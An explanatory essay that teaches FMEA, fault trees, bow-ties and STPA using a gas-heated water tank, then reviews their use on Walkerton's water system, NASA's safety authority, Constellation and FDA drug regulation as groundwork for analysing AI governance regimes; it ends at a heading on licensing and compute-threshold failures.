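# Engineering hazard analysis applied to AI governance: FMEA, fault trees, bow-ties and STPA

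## What do the four hazard methods do, and what do they assume?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. They apply it to aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and trains, preferably before the system is built, when changes cost little. The best-known methods include failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, bow-ties and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

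Researchers have been applying these methods to artificial intelligence for some years. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the classical tools might apply to the most advanced models. In much of this work, the system under study is an AI model or the company that builds it. A governance regime, meaning the laws, treaties, company policies, official bodies and procedures used to oversee AI development, is also a system with parts that can fail. Officials may grant a licence and never check whether its conditions are met. Legislators may set a compute threshold (an amount of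 training computation above which legal duties apply) so high that no dangerous model reaches it. A developer's staff may not consult its published safety framework, the policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

Engineers built the methods for machines, however, and they are easiest to learn on a machine. One example is a hot-water tank heated by a gas burner. A sensor measures the water temperature and passes the reading to a controller, which shuts the gas valve when the water is hot enough. If the pressure climbs anyway, a relief valve on top of the tank opens and lets the steam out. The example comes from the original Bell Laboratories study of fault trees. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces the study's diagram.

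### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is the oldest of the four. Thomas traces it to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. The aerospace industry refined it in the 1960s, and NASA used it on Apollo. By the 1970s it had spread to civil aviation, car making and offshore oil.

The analyst begins by listing the components of the system. For each component he or she writes down the failure modes, the ways in which it can stop doing what its designers intended: a valve can stick open, and it can also stick shut. Next come the causes of each mode and its effects on the system as a whole. The last step is to rank the rows, and a common way to do so is the risk priority number:

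risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection difficulty

Each factor is a rating from 1 to 10, so the product runs from 1 to 1,000. A 10 for detection difficulty means nobody would notice the fault in time. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measurements, which they are not, but the product gives a team an order in which to work. A related method, FMECA (the C stands for criticality), ranks each failure mode by the severity and probability of its effects.

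For the tank the worksheet might look like this, with ratings invented for the illustration:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect while everything else works | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Stuck shut | None at first; the last protection is gone | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Tank wall | Corroded | Bursts at normal pressure | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Sensor | Reads too low | Burner stays on; relief valve lifts | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
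| Controller | Sends no signal to close | Burner stays on; relief valve lifts | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Gas valve | Stuck open | Burner stays on; relief valve lifts | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Gas valve | Stuck shut | No hot water | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The severity of 9 in the top row reflects a decision to assume a further fault, since a seized relief valve does no harm by itself. An analyst who rated only its immediate effect would give it a severity of 1 and a score of 27, which would move it from first place to fifth. FMEA itself considers one fault at a time, with the rest of the system working, so the table has no row for the most feared case, in which the sensor misreads while the relief valve is seized.

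NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the benefit of analysing a system part by part. In its example, two amplifiers work in parallel, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If any failure brought the system down, the chance of losing it would be about two in a thousand. But 90 per cent of amplifier failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier covers, and only the remaining 10 per cent are or might be critical. Separating the failure modes lowers the estimate to two in ten thousand. The handbook also describes an extension called the double failure matrix, which considers faults in pairs but is practical only when there are few redundant components. It warns that teams can mistake filling in forms for doing the analysis.

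### Fault trees

A fault tree instead starts with the accident. Bell Laboratories developed the technique under a US Air Force contract to find which combinations of faults could launch a Minuteman missile by mistake. Thomas gives the year as 1961, while Rausand (2005) puts the first use in 1962. The full missile analysis consisted of three trees, one for each unwanted event.

In Rausand's account, the analyst first defines the system, its boundary conditions and the top event, which is the accident to explain. The analyst then builds the fault tree downwards, asking at each level what would be enough to cause the event above, until the branches end in basic events that need no further breakdown. AND gates and OR gates join the levels. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analyst next extracts the minimal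 cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event, and studies what they have in common. If figures are available, the analyst then does a calculation.

The top event in the Bell Laboratories tree is the rupture of the tank. It sits above an AND gate with two inputs, the failure of the relief valve to lift and an OR gate over three faults in the heating control: the sensor does not signal the controller, the controller does not signal the gas valve, or the gas valve does not close. That gives three minimal cut sets, each pairing the relief valve with one of the control faults. The relief valve plus two control faults would also burst the tank, but that set is not minimal because only one of the control faults is needed. The relief valve is in every set, so an engineer with money for one improvement would look there first.

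For events that are independent of one another, the gates translate into arithmetic:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula multiplies together the chances that each lower event does not occur and subtracts the product from one, because the upper event is avoided only if none of the lower events occurs. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that over a year the sensor has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the controller 1 per cent, the gas valve 3 per cent and the relief valve 1 per cent. The chance that the heating control fails is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 5.9 per cent. Multiplying this by the relief valve's 1 per cent gives a chance of rupture of about 0.059 per cent, roughly one in 1,700. Because such numbers are small, analysts often simply add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which here gives 0.06 per cent.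 A second relief valve would make the result a hundred times smaller, provided that no shared cause, such as limescale, seizes both.

Stamatelatos and colleagues analyse a different tank, which is filled by an electric pump and has no relief valve. Their fault tree has five minimal cut sets. Two are single events: the tank itself fails, or a relay that should cut the pump's power sticks closed. The other three each pair a faulty pressure switch with one other event. With the component probabilities they assume, the cut set probabilities add up to about 3.5 in 100,000 (the handbook prints 3.4), and the relay accounts for 86 per cent of that. Students who attempt the exercise most often go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch and miss the relay. The most useful finding, which requires no arithmetic, is that the design monitors its own controls when it should monitor the pressure.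 The handbook recommends adding a relief valve and removing the timer that was meant as a backstop.

A fault tree can also leave out a cause of failure. The NASA tree has a branch for a tank that fails by itself. The Bell Laboratories tree has none, although a corroded wall can burst at normal pressure while the sensor, the controller and both valves are working. If the chance of that were 0.05 per cent a year, adding the branch would nearly double the result above. Going through the parts list, as in FMEA, would have identified the tank wall at once. Thomas observes that the technique has rules for connecting faults but offers little help in finding them, so the tree records what its builder already knew. He reproduces a published tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that omits the case where an alert appears on the screen but nobody sees it.

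### Bow-ties

A bow-tie diagram puts the top event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Lines connect each cause and consequence to the event, and across each line the analyst draws the barriers meant to interrupt it. Koessler and Schuett recommend the technique to AI companies because it is simple and directs attention to controls. Its early history is poorly documented, but it is usually traced to the chemical company ICI in the late 1970s, and Royal Dutch Shell is usually credited with making it routine in the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

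Following the diagram, the analyst first names the hazard, here hot water under pressure, and the top event, again the rupture of the tank. The analyst then lists the causes that could lead to the rupture and the barriers that could stop each one from doing so. Next, the analyst lists the consequences of the rupture and the barriers that could limit the harm from each. Finally, the team identifies what might disable each barrier and who looks after it.

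In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use a burst tank to illustrate how engineers think about chains of events: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the wall gives way at operating pressure, and fragments fly. A bow-tie diagram of the tank has the rupture at its centre and at least two lines leading to it from the left. One starts from overheating, with the temperature control and the relief valve as barriers. Another starts from corrosion, which a relief valve does nothing to prevent, though a protective lining and a yearly inspection of the wall might. On the right, one line runs from the rupture to people struck by fragments, with a reinforced room and a locked door as barriers, and another runs to a gas fire, with a cut-off at the mains and a sprinkler.

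A barrier in a bow-tie must be able to stop the sequence by itself. The sensor cannot, because even a correct reading has no effect unless the controller acts on it and the gas valve moves. So the sensor, the controller and the gas valve are one barrier in the bow-tie, although they are three separate events in the fault tree. Counting them as three barriers is an easy mistake, and it makes a system look much safer than it is.

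The right half of the diagram resembles another older technique, the event tree, which analysts devised for a 1974 study of reactor safety after a complete fault tree had proved too large to handle. In an event tree, each barrier either works or fails, and the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path, provided the barriers fail independently. The same calculation is possible in a bow-tie under the same condition, but many bow-ties include no numbers and show only which causes have several barriers, one or none. They don't show whether a barrier works in practice, so a locked door that somebody props open every morning looks the same in the diagram as one that stays locked.

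### Systems-theoretic process analysis

STPA is the newest of the four methods and differs most from the others. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an account of how accidents happen that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STPA starts with how a system is controlled, rather than with its components or a particular accident. The analyst asks who or what controls the system, by which actions, and in what circumstances each action would be dangerous.

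Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps. In the first, the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss may be of anything they value, such as a life or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For the tank, the losses might be injury, damage to the building and a day without hot water. The hazards include pressure above what the wall can withstand, hot water escaping where people are standing, and the tank delivering only cold water. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as that the pressure must stay below what the wall can withstand.

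The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who directs whom, by what actions, and with what feedback. The thermostat opens and shuts the gas valve and receives the temperature. A building manager, one level up, sets the target temperature and sees a display. The map also includes a maintenance technician, because they can close off the relief valve to test it. Every controller, human or automatic, works from a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. The thermostat's model is a stored reading, and the technician's is a belief about whether the burner is on. An arrow on the map means that an instruction can be sent, but Leveson and Thomas insist that it does not mean anyone will obey.

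In the third step the analyst takes each control action and looks for the contexts in which it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, here for two of the tank's control actions:

| Control action | Not given | Given in the wrong circumstances | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller holds the gas valve shut | Water is already too hot | Water is cold and people need it | Pressure has already passed the limit | Gas returns before the water has cooled |
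| Technician closes off the relief valve | Technician then unscrews it from a hot tank | Burner is lit | Burner is off but the water has not yet cooled | Relief valve stays closed off after the test |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, and they have a logical case, because an action is either missing or present, and if it is present, the fault lies in the action itself, its timing or its duration. But this completeness applies only to the table's column headings. Analysts still have to think of the circumstances that go in the cells, and they must already have included the technician in the control structure.

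The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe action could be ordered but not carried out. Suppose the technician closes off the relief valve while the burner is lit. According to the job sheet, the gas has been off since morning, but a colleague who wanted hot water relit the burner at noon. The technician followed the procedure, the colleague broke no rule, and every valve works. A remedy follows from the scenario, such as a lock that prevents anyone from closing off the relief valve while gas is flowing. This step also covers ordinary breakage. If the gas valve is ordered to close but sticks, a safe action has not been carried out, and the sticking valve is the same basic event that appeared at the bottom of the fault tree.

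STPA produces a list of requirements and deliberately leaves out probabilities, since Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method. The analyst must keep an unsafe action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists or the circumstances are rare. A team that has to choose between forty requirements therefore gets less help from STPA than from a ranked worksheet, although it can still sort the requirements by the losses they would prevent.

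### Two models of how accidents happen

FMEA, fault trees and bow-ties all treat an accident as a chain of events. Something breaks, which causes another event, and so on until somebody is hurt. AND and OR gates allow several chains to meet, but the accident is still modeled as events causing other events. Prevention then consists of making the parts more reliable, duplicating them, or placing barriers between links. According to Leveson and Thomas, dividing up a system this way is sound if four conditions hold: the parts operate independently, each behaves the same when tested alone as it does in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and their interactions can be studied in pairs. They grant that these conditions are true, or close enough, for electromechanical equipment like the tank.

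STAMP treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a system's behaviour isn't kept within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible cause. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs, sensors and software all behaved as designed. The software was programmed to switch off the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced a false touchdown signal. Engineers could have expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

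Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979, is a mixed case, though closer to the tank. A relief valve stuck open, which was an ordinary failure. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve was shut, and a gauge showed enough water because steam trapped in the core had distorted the level. Thomas notes that both instruments operated exactly as their designers had specified. The operators relied on them and switched off the emergency cooling pumps. Analysts looking only for broken parts would have found the valve but had no reason to question the lamp.

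The hot-water tank can go wrong in the same way. If the installer mounts the temperature sensor beside the cold-water inlet, the sensor will correctly measure the temperature there while the water at the top of the tank boils. An FMEA worksheet has a row for a sensor that reads too low, but this sensor's reading is accurate.

How deep the difference goes is debatable. A fault tree may contain anything its author thinks of, and Stamatelatos and colleagues explicitly allow human errors and software errors as basic events. They also recognise the command fault, in which a component works properly but at the wrong moment because it received a wrong signal. An analyst could draw a box labelled "sensor in the wrong place", but nothing in the procedure prompts it, whereas in every STPA the analyst asks what the controller knows and how it knows it. Thomas reports that fault trees often ignore software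 or give it one box, "software failure", with nothing underneath. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, for less time and money. But they developed and teach the method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own workshops on it, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as a result.

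### What the methods take for granted

The four methods share some assumptions that textbooks spend little time on, because they are harmless in settings like a boiler room.

The methods assume that someone knows the system's parts. An FMEA begins with a parts list, and Thomas points out that a fault tree depends on some model of the system, usually one in the analyst's head. STPA requires the least knowledge at the start, since an analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one thing to control, and fill in the rest later. But the diagram will still omit any controller that nobody knows about. This is rarely a problem with a tank, because the manufacturer has the drawings.

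The methods also need an agreed purpose. Nobody wants the tank to burst, so the analysis can start from there. Stamatelatos and colleagues use this kind of agreement to justify studying failure. They argue that people may disagree about whether an aircraft that flies lower and carries less than planned is a success, but will agree that it has failed if it crashes. In STPA, the losses are whatever the stakeholders declare unacceptable, and the hazards, constraints and unsafe control actions all derive from them. Stakeholders must therefore agree on the losses first, or they will end up with different analyses.

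Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the things that the designers can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind, so they treat the release as a hazard within the system and the wind as part of its surroundings. The tank's boundary runs around the boiler room, so the diagram leaves out the price of gas, even though that price may lead the building manager to put off an inspection.

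The last assumption is that failures do not adapt to the analysis or the safeguards. Corrosion does not move to the part of the wall that the inspector skips, and a gas valve does not stick more often because somebody has fitted a relief valve. This assumption lets engineers count past failures and expect the rate to continue. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that people and software do not fail at random in this way, and STPA allows for a technician who is misinformed or a pilot who ignores an instruction. A person who studies the safeguards to get around them fits the assumption even less well.

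In AI governance, the control structure above the model consists of organisations with lawyers, budgets and rivals. A developer trains and releases models, a regulator can grant, refuse or withdraw permission, and perhaps a treaty body checks whether states keep their promises. They are connected by duties: to report a training run above the compute threshold, to test a model before its release, to let an inspector in, and to stop when ordered. A duty that nobody performs corresponds to the stuck valve, reports and test results to the temperature reading, and the power to order a halt to the gas valve. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit that work, and regulators compare the results with a limit fixed beforehand. They also describe a difficulty that the maker of a tank does not have. Developers obtain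 current AI models by optimising billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and have no complete blueprint of the logic inside, so the model at the bottom of the control structure is itself partly unknown.

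## What did these methods find when applied to institutions before AI?

Safety engineers began to analyse management in the 1970s, starting from the fault tree, which Johnson's Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) extended from equipment to organisations. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, complain that MORT became a checklist of 1,500 practices so general that they apply to everything. Typical questions are whether supervisors had enough training and whether senior executives took visible personal action on safety. Leveson also tried adding layers of organisational causes above the chain of events, and tested this on eight aerospace accidents. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) reports that the layers helped to separate what had happened from people's explanations of it, but did little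 to help analysts choose which organisational causes to include.

She concluded that organisations needed a different kind of model, perhaps one based on systems theory, and developed STAMP. With colleagues and students at MIT, she then applied it to a public water system, to NASA twice, and to the regulation of medicines in the United States. Most of the people who tested STAMP on institutions were therefore its own developers.

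### Adding time to the control structure

A control structure describes a system at one moment. It can show that inspectors report to a ministry, but not why the ministry might have half as many inspectors five years later. To model such changes, the MIT group combined STAMP with system dynamics, a way of modelling feedback that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change, as when sales pay for advertising that brings more sales. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a room cools and the thermostat turns on the heating. Delays make both kinds of loop harder to manage because people may overcorrect before their first action takes effect, as an impatient helmsman does when a ship responds slowly to its rudder.

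Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation*, introduce the arithmetic with a group of 100 people, one of whom knows a piece of news:

new hearers per period = (people who know × people who do not know) ÷ 100

At the start this gives 1 × 99 ÷ 100, or about one new hearer per period. The number rises to 25 when half the group knows, then falls as fewer people are left who have not heard. A computer repeats the calculation for each period and draws the curve.

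The group's NASA models work the same way, but with hundreds of variables instead of two. Nobody can directly measure some of these, such as the credibility of an office, so the modellers had to choose a scale and a starting value and decide how strongly one variable affects another. The simulated curves show what follows from these assumptions rather than observations of NASA. They can still be useful, because people are bad at working out the combined effect of a dozen loops.

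### A water system in Ontario

In May 2000, bacteria entered the public water supply of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. About 2,300 of its 4,600 residents fell ill and seven people died. To study the case, Leveson designed a safe water system from scratch with STPA, then compared it with the one Ontario had.

Leveson's analysis began with one hazard, the public's exposure to harmful contaminants in drinking water, and two constraints. Water quality must not fall to a dangerous level, and if it does, health officials must reduce the public's exposure, for instance by telling people to boil their water. She assigned the first constraint to the local utility and the environment ministry, and the second to the health ministry and its local office. Then she asked what each would need to know. The environment ministry, for example, needs to see the utility's test results to supervise it. The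 laboratory could send the results to the utility, which would pass them on, or to the utility and the ministry at the same time. Leveson points out that direct reporting prevents the utility from misreporting the results to the ministry, by mistake or on purpose.

Ontario's real system had no dependable line of either kind. The province closed its own testing laboratories in 1996, and private ones took over the work. A guideline directed laboratories to report unsafe samples to the ministry and the local medical officer, but no law required the private ones to do so. In Walkerton, the utility's manager lied about the existence of bad test results. The ministry had little capacity to find out for itself because it had laid off 900 of its 2,400 monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement staff. One of the town's wells was also shallow and open to contamination from the surface. Rules issued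 in 1994 required continuous chlorine monitoring in wells of this type, but the ministry had no programme to check which existing wells the rules covered. Leveson believes that automatic monitors and shut-off valves would have prevented the deaths.

Her system dynamics model also explains how the controls wore away. When a government cuts oversight, accidents do not follow at once. In the meantime, the lack of accidents makes the remaining rules look like red tape, which strengthens the case for further cuts. An accident would eventually reverse the pressure, but most of the protection can disappear before one happens.

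The facts in this account are reliable because they come from an official inquiry. But Leveson had the inquiry's report when she designed her ideal system, so the close match between her design and the missing parts is not evidence that STPA would have found the gaps beforehand. The exercise does show, as she claims, that the method can represent a government as well as a machine.

The central finding was not new either. In 1997 Ontario's health minister wrote to the environment minister asking for legislation to ensure that the authorities were told about bad test results, and the environment minister declined. The provincial Ombudsman reported that the cuts had left the government unable to provide services it was legally bound to provide. The environment commissioner's annual reports in the four years before the outbreak recommended a groundwater strategy. A control structure diagram drawn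 in 1997 would have shown the missing reporting line, but two ministers were already corresponding about it. The obstacle was a government that had set up a Red Tape Commission to reduce reporting requirements.

### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The MIT group had a chance to analyse NASA's organisation before the outcome was known. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the accident investigators recommended an Independent Technical Authority, a body of senior engineers who would control technical requirements. Their budgets and managers would be separate from those of the projects they judged.

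The group's interest had begun with a simple diagram of how the shuttle programme became unsafe. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Each problem engineers solved also made managers more complacent, and budget cuts reduced safety work further. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, turned the diagram into a small simulation in which risk rises unnoticed, causes an accident, falls as attention returns and then rises again. They concluded that a programme needs the closest safety scrutiny when it appears most successful. NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer then asked them to analyse the risks of the new authority, which they did in the summer of 2005.

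They first defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions leading to an accident. From this they derived requirements, for example that safety decisions must be independent of cost and schedule. They then drew the control structure from NASA's implementation plan and traced each requirement to whoever was responsible for meeting it. This exposed some omissions and some overlapping duties that could lead to conflict.

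For the hazard analysis, the team adapted STPA's categories of unsafe control action to a body that makes decisions. The authority could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe and lose support as a result, take too long to decide, or decide correctly but have no effect on what NASA built. The team applied these categories to each responsibility in the structure. For the chief engineer's duty to maintain technical standards, for example, it identified four risks: nobody writes the standards, the standards are inadequate, outside pressure weakens them over time, or they stay the same while conditions change.

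The full list had 250 risks, and the team considered most of them important. To make it manageable, they sorted the risks into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that NASA's standard processes could handle. About three quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the simulation, which the team used to see how sensitive each one was.

The simulation was a larger version of the shuttle model, with nine connected parts. The team ran it 200 times, each time randomly changing the figures that described the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction (a Monte Carlo analysis). They found two patterns in the results.

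In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became effective, then slowly became less so as success made people complacent and managers moved resources to more urgent work. Its effectiveness settled at a level that kept risk low for most of the simulated period. In the other runs, where the authority had, for instance, too few resources or no power over operational decisions, its effectiveness also rose at first but then collapsed. Accidents became frequent, and NASA responded by putting more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them. Its overloaded staff issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

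The 75 per cent figure is the share of tested input combinations that ended well, not the probability of success, and the team chose both the starting values and the 30 per cent band. Each run also covered 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, far longer than an organisation's structure could be expected to last. In the successful runs, an accident occurs around month 850. Dulac and colleagues attributed it to ageing equipment in 2005, but in the 2007 report they say that they inserted an accident near the end of the simulations. The more credible result is that an authority that starts with too little power may collapse and not recover when it finally receives resources.

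The team also looked for early warnings of rising risk. Waivers accumulate when risk is high, but in the simulation they increased only after risk had begun to climb. The number of problems under investigation rose with risk, so it gave earlier notice, but this count stays low if nobody tells the authority about problems. The team therefore suggested also watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. They acknowledged that all these indicators still needed testing on the real organisation.

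One of the most useful findings was that the authority's senior engineers, known as technical warrant holders, had independent budgets and managers, but the trusted agents who supplied them with information did not. The trusted agents also worked on the projects under review, so they were still exposed to the schedule and budget pressures that the authority was meant to be free from. Much of the safety analysis that the authority relied on also came from employees outside it. A careful reader of the plan could have noticed both problems without a computer, but the accident investigators' recommendation of independence was not enough to reveal them.

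The team gave NASA a list of recommended changes to the authority's policies and structure. It is nearly impossible to say how well the forecast held up, because NASA reorganised so quickly that the model, based on a March 2005 plan, soon stopped matching the agency. The shuttle flew until 2011 without another fatal accident, which is consistent with the successful pattern but also with greater care after *Columbia*, luck, and the short time involved.

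### Schedule pressure in the exploration programme

NASA's exploration directorate, which was developing the Constellation spacecraft, commissioned a second study in 2006. This time, as well as using documents, the team interviewed 44 NASA employees at headquarters and three of the agency's centres. They held 41 sessions over three months, usually lasting about an hour each. They drafted a model before the first interview and revised it as they went, with interviewees helping to correct it.

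The team showed interviewees a list of 16 responsibilities, including deciding what counts as an anomaly and resolving conflicts between managers, and asked who should hold each one. Of the 44 interviewees, 29 answered, and they disagreed to some extent about every item. This finding does not depend on the simulation. In STPA terms, the controllers had different understandings of the control structure they belonged to.

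The team then used the model to compare management policies. According to Dulac and colleagues, it gave these results:

| Change made in the model | Effect on schedule and cost | Effect on the safety of the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive enforcement of the schedule | Completion time changes by less than 2 per cent; little effect on cost | Much worse |
| Higher priority for safety work | Cost falls | Much better |
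| Larger schedule reserves | Development time falls significantly | Better |
| More power for safety staff | Slightly worse | Much better |
| Respected leaders in safety jobs | Minimal | Much better |
| Frequent small changes to requirements | Nearly as bad as rare large changes | Nearly as bad as rare large changes |

The first row is the most striking. In the model, managers respond to delays by applying pressure, which makes people work faster for a while but also exhausts them. Tired engineers get less done and make mistakes that need correcting, so most of the time gained is lost. Good safety analysis early in the design prevents rework later, so costs in the model fall when safety gets a higher priority.

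But the modellers built exhaustion and rework into the model, so it could hardly have shown that pressure is harmless. Official reports on both shuttle accidents had also blamed schedule pressure, and interviewees brought it up often. The simulation adds an estimate of how much time schedule pressure saves, which is almost none. An experienced manager might well dispute that, and the figure of 2 per cent depends on numbers that the team had to assume.

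The team also lacked the time and money to apply the full method. They did not complete the detailed list of responsibilities in the control structure, so they could not generate a complete list of risks as they had in 2005. They asked experts instead, which they describe as a more classic and less complete procedure. They called their findings preliminary and their model a starting point. The findings could never be compared with the results of a completed program, because the US government cancelled Constellation in 2010, before it had carried any astronauts.

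### Vioxx and the regulation of medicines

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after evidence that it could damage the heart. In *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (2010), a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, Couturier cites an estimate of 27,000 deaths in the United States and asks how the drug stayed on the market for more than five years. Leveson, Couturier and colleagues give a shorter version of the analysis in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*.

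Medicines required a change in the method. In many engineered systems, such as missiles, doing nothing is safe, but keeping a drug from patients can harm them as much as giving them a bad one. The analysis therefore counts patients going without an effective treatment as a hazard, along with patients receiving an unsafe drug or taking a drug unsafely.

The control structure runs from Congress through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to drug companies, doctors and patients, with researchers, journals and insurers alongside. The two FDA offices that matter most are the Office of New Drugs, which reviews applications for approval, and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which watches for problems after approval and advises on them.

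The team traced each safety goal to the bodies responsible for it and found no obvious gaps, but they found a less visible problem with shared duties. The FDA, the company and the doctors were all supposed to watch for side effects, so each could assume the others were doing it. The rule that companies must report the harmful effects they learn of could also backfire, because it gives them a reason not to run studies that might reveal any.

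The system dynamics models describe how doctors' decisions to prescribe a drug, and the FDA's or the company's decision to withdraw it, determined who was exposed. Prescriptions bring in money, some of which pays for marketing that leads to more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should balance this loop, but they arrived only after doctors had written millions of prescriptions. Fees from drug companies paid for a significant part of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, which in the model gives the office an incentive to keep profitable drugs on sale. The FDA's surveillance office could recommend a withdrawal but not order one.

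Parts of this account are on record. For example, FDA scientists could not rely on the agency's own database of side effects and established the risk to the heart with data from Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider. The strength of the various pressures is harder to establish, because Merck's internal data were proprietary and tied up in litigation. The team could check only parts of the model against figures, and asked experts from industry, medicine, academia and the FDA to review the rest. They used the complete models only for qualitative reasoning, so their policy conclusions come from tracing arrows on a diagram rather than from a simulation with measured inputs.

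They used the diagram to judge the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which Congress passed after the Vioxx affair. Most of its provisions would work, they concluded, especially a better information system and the FDA's increased authority to monitor the safety of drugs after approval. They admit that most of these results are "not very surprising". Their criticisms are more specific:

- The Act paid for safety monitoring largely with industry fees, which could expose the surveillance office to the same financial pressure as the Office of New Drugs.
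- It gave the FDA many new tasks and no assurance of enough staff to carry them out.
- It left the surveillance office as an adviser, without authority to overrule the office that had approved the drug.
- It changed the FDA but did little about the pressures on doctors, journals and companies, which could undermine the reform.

Much of this was already public. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed drug safety before Congress acted. *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of the committee's report, examines the FDA's management, structure and external environment and calls for urgent cultural change. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) reported that the committee wanted the surveillance office to have a more formal role and most advisory panel members to have no significant financial ties to the companies concerned. Leveson and colleagues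 themselves credit the committee with proposing public money for monitoring and a fixed six-year term for the head of the FDA. They identify studies comparing one treatment with another and the degree of certainty needed before a recall as important issues that both the committee and Congress had left out. A map of the whole system helped most with the last criticism in the list, that reforming a single body leaves the surrounding pressures intact.

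Later events fit the criticisms reasonably well, though they are weak evidence. An Associated Press story, Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Yet to Institute Post-Vioxx Recommendations* (2009), reported that the agency had still not reorganised its staff to monitor safety better. The story came out before Couturier's thesis, so on that point the thesis described a known situation. Gaffney (2012) reported in *Researchers* that three academics who had worked on another Institute of Medicine report argued that the FDA's assessment of drugs after approval still needed serious reform. Almost a decade after the withdrawal of Vioxx, The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* quoted critics who saw no improvement in the monitoring of approved drugs despite the Act. If they were right, the MIT team's doubts were justified, but its prediction that most of the reforms would work was too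 optimistic. These are opinions about the system, not counts of patients harmed, and none isolates the effect of industry fees.

### What the aviation authorities concluded

People who had not invented STPA later came to support it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a joint review by specialists from the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. More than 80 per cent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the established methods well.

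The participants learned STPA in workshops and applied it to real systems that had already passed a standard safety assessment. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had emerged in use, which neither the STPA teams nor the original assessors had known about. According to the review, the participants had found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that the earlier assessments had missed. They also judged that STPA handles software and human behaviour better, and recommended that their organisations include it in safety assessment. In hindsight, most believed it would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, more reliably than current practice.

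Keeping the known problems from the participants until they had finished strengthened the design, but the choice of test cases favoured STPA. Flaws that appear only in service are ones the standard assessment missed, so the exercise could show STPA catching flaws that other methods had missed, but not how often other methods catch flaws that STPA misses. Only controlled comparisons can show that. The findings also come from surveys and discussions among people who had just taken part in the training. Although the participants were independent, the report's first author, John Thomas, wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and his co-author was one of the project's sponsors at the US Federal Aviation Administration. The report states that it is not the agency's policy.

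The review tested STPA mainly on aircraft systems and only indirectly on institutions, but the participants also discussed their own regulatory systems. They raised a problem that has little to do with how good a method is. A manufacturer that tries a more powerful analysis may discover new dangers in its product. If the regulator does not require that analysis, reporting them could delay certification and invite questions that competitors using older methods will not face. The participants concluded that, without clear rules on new methods, companies have little or no incentive to share what they find.

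## In what ways can a licensing or compute-threshold regime fail?

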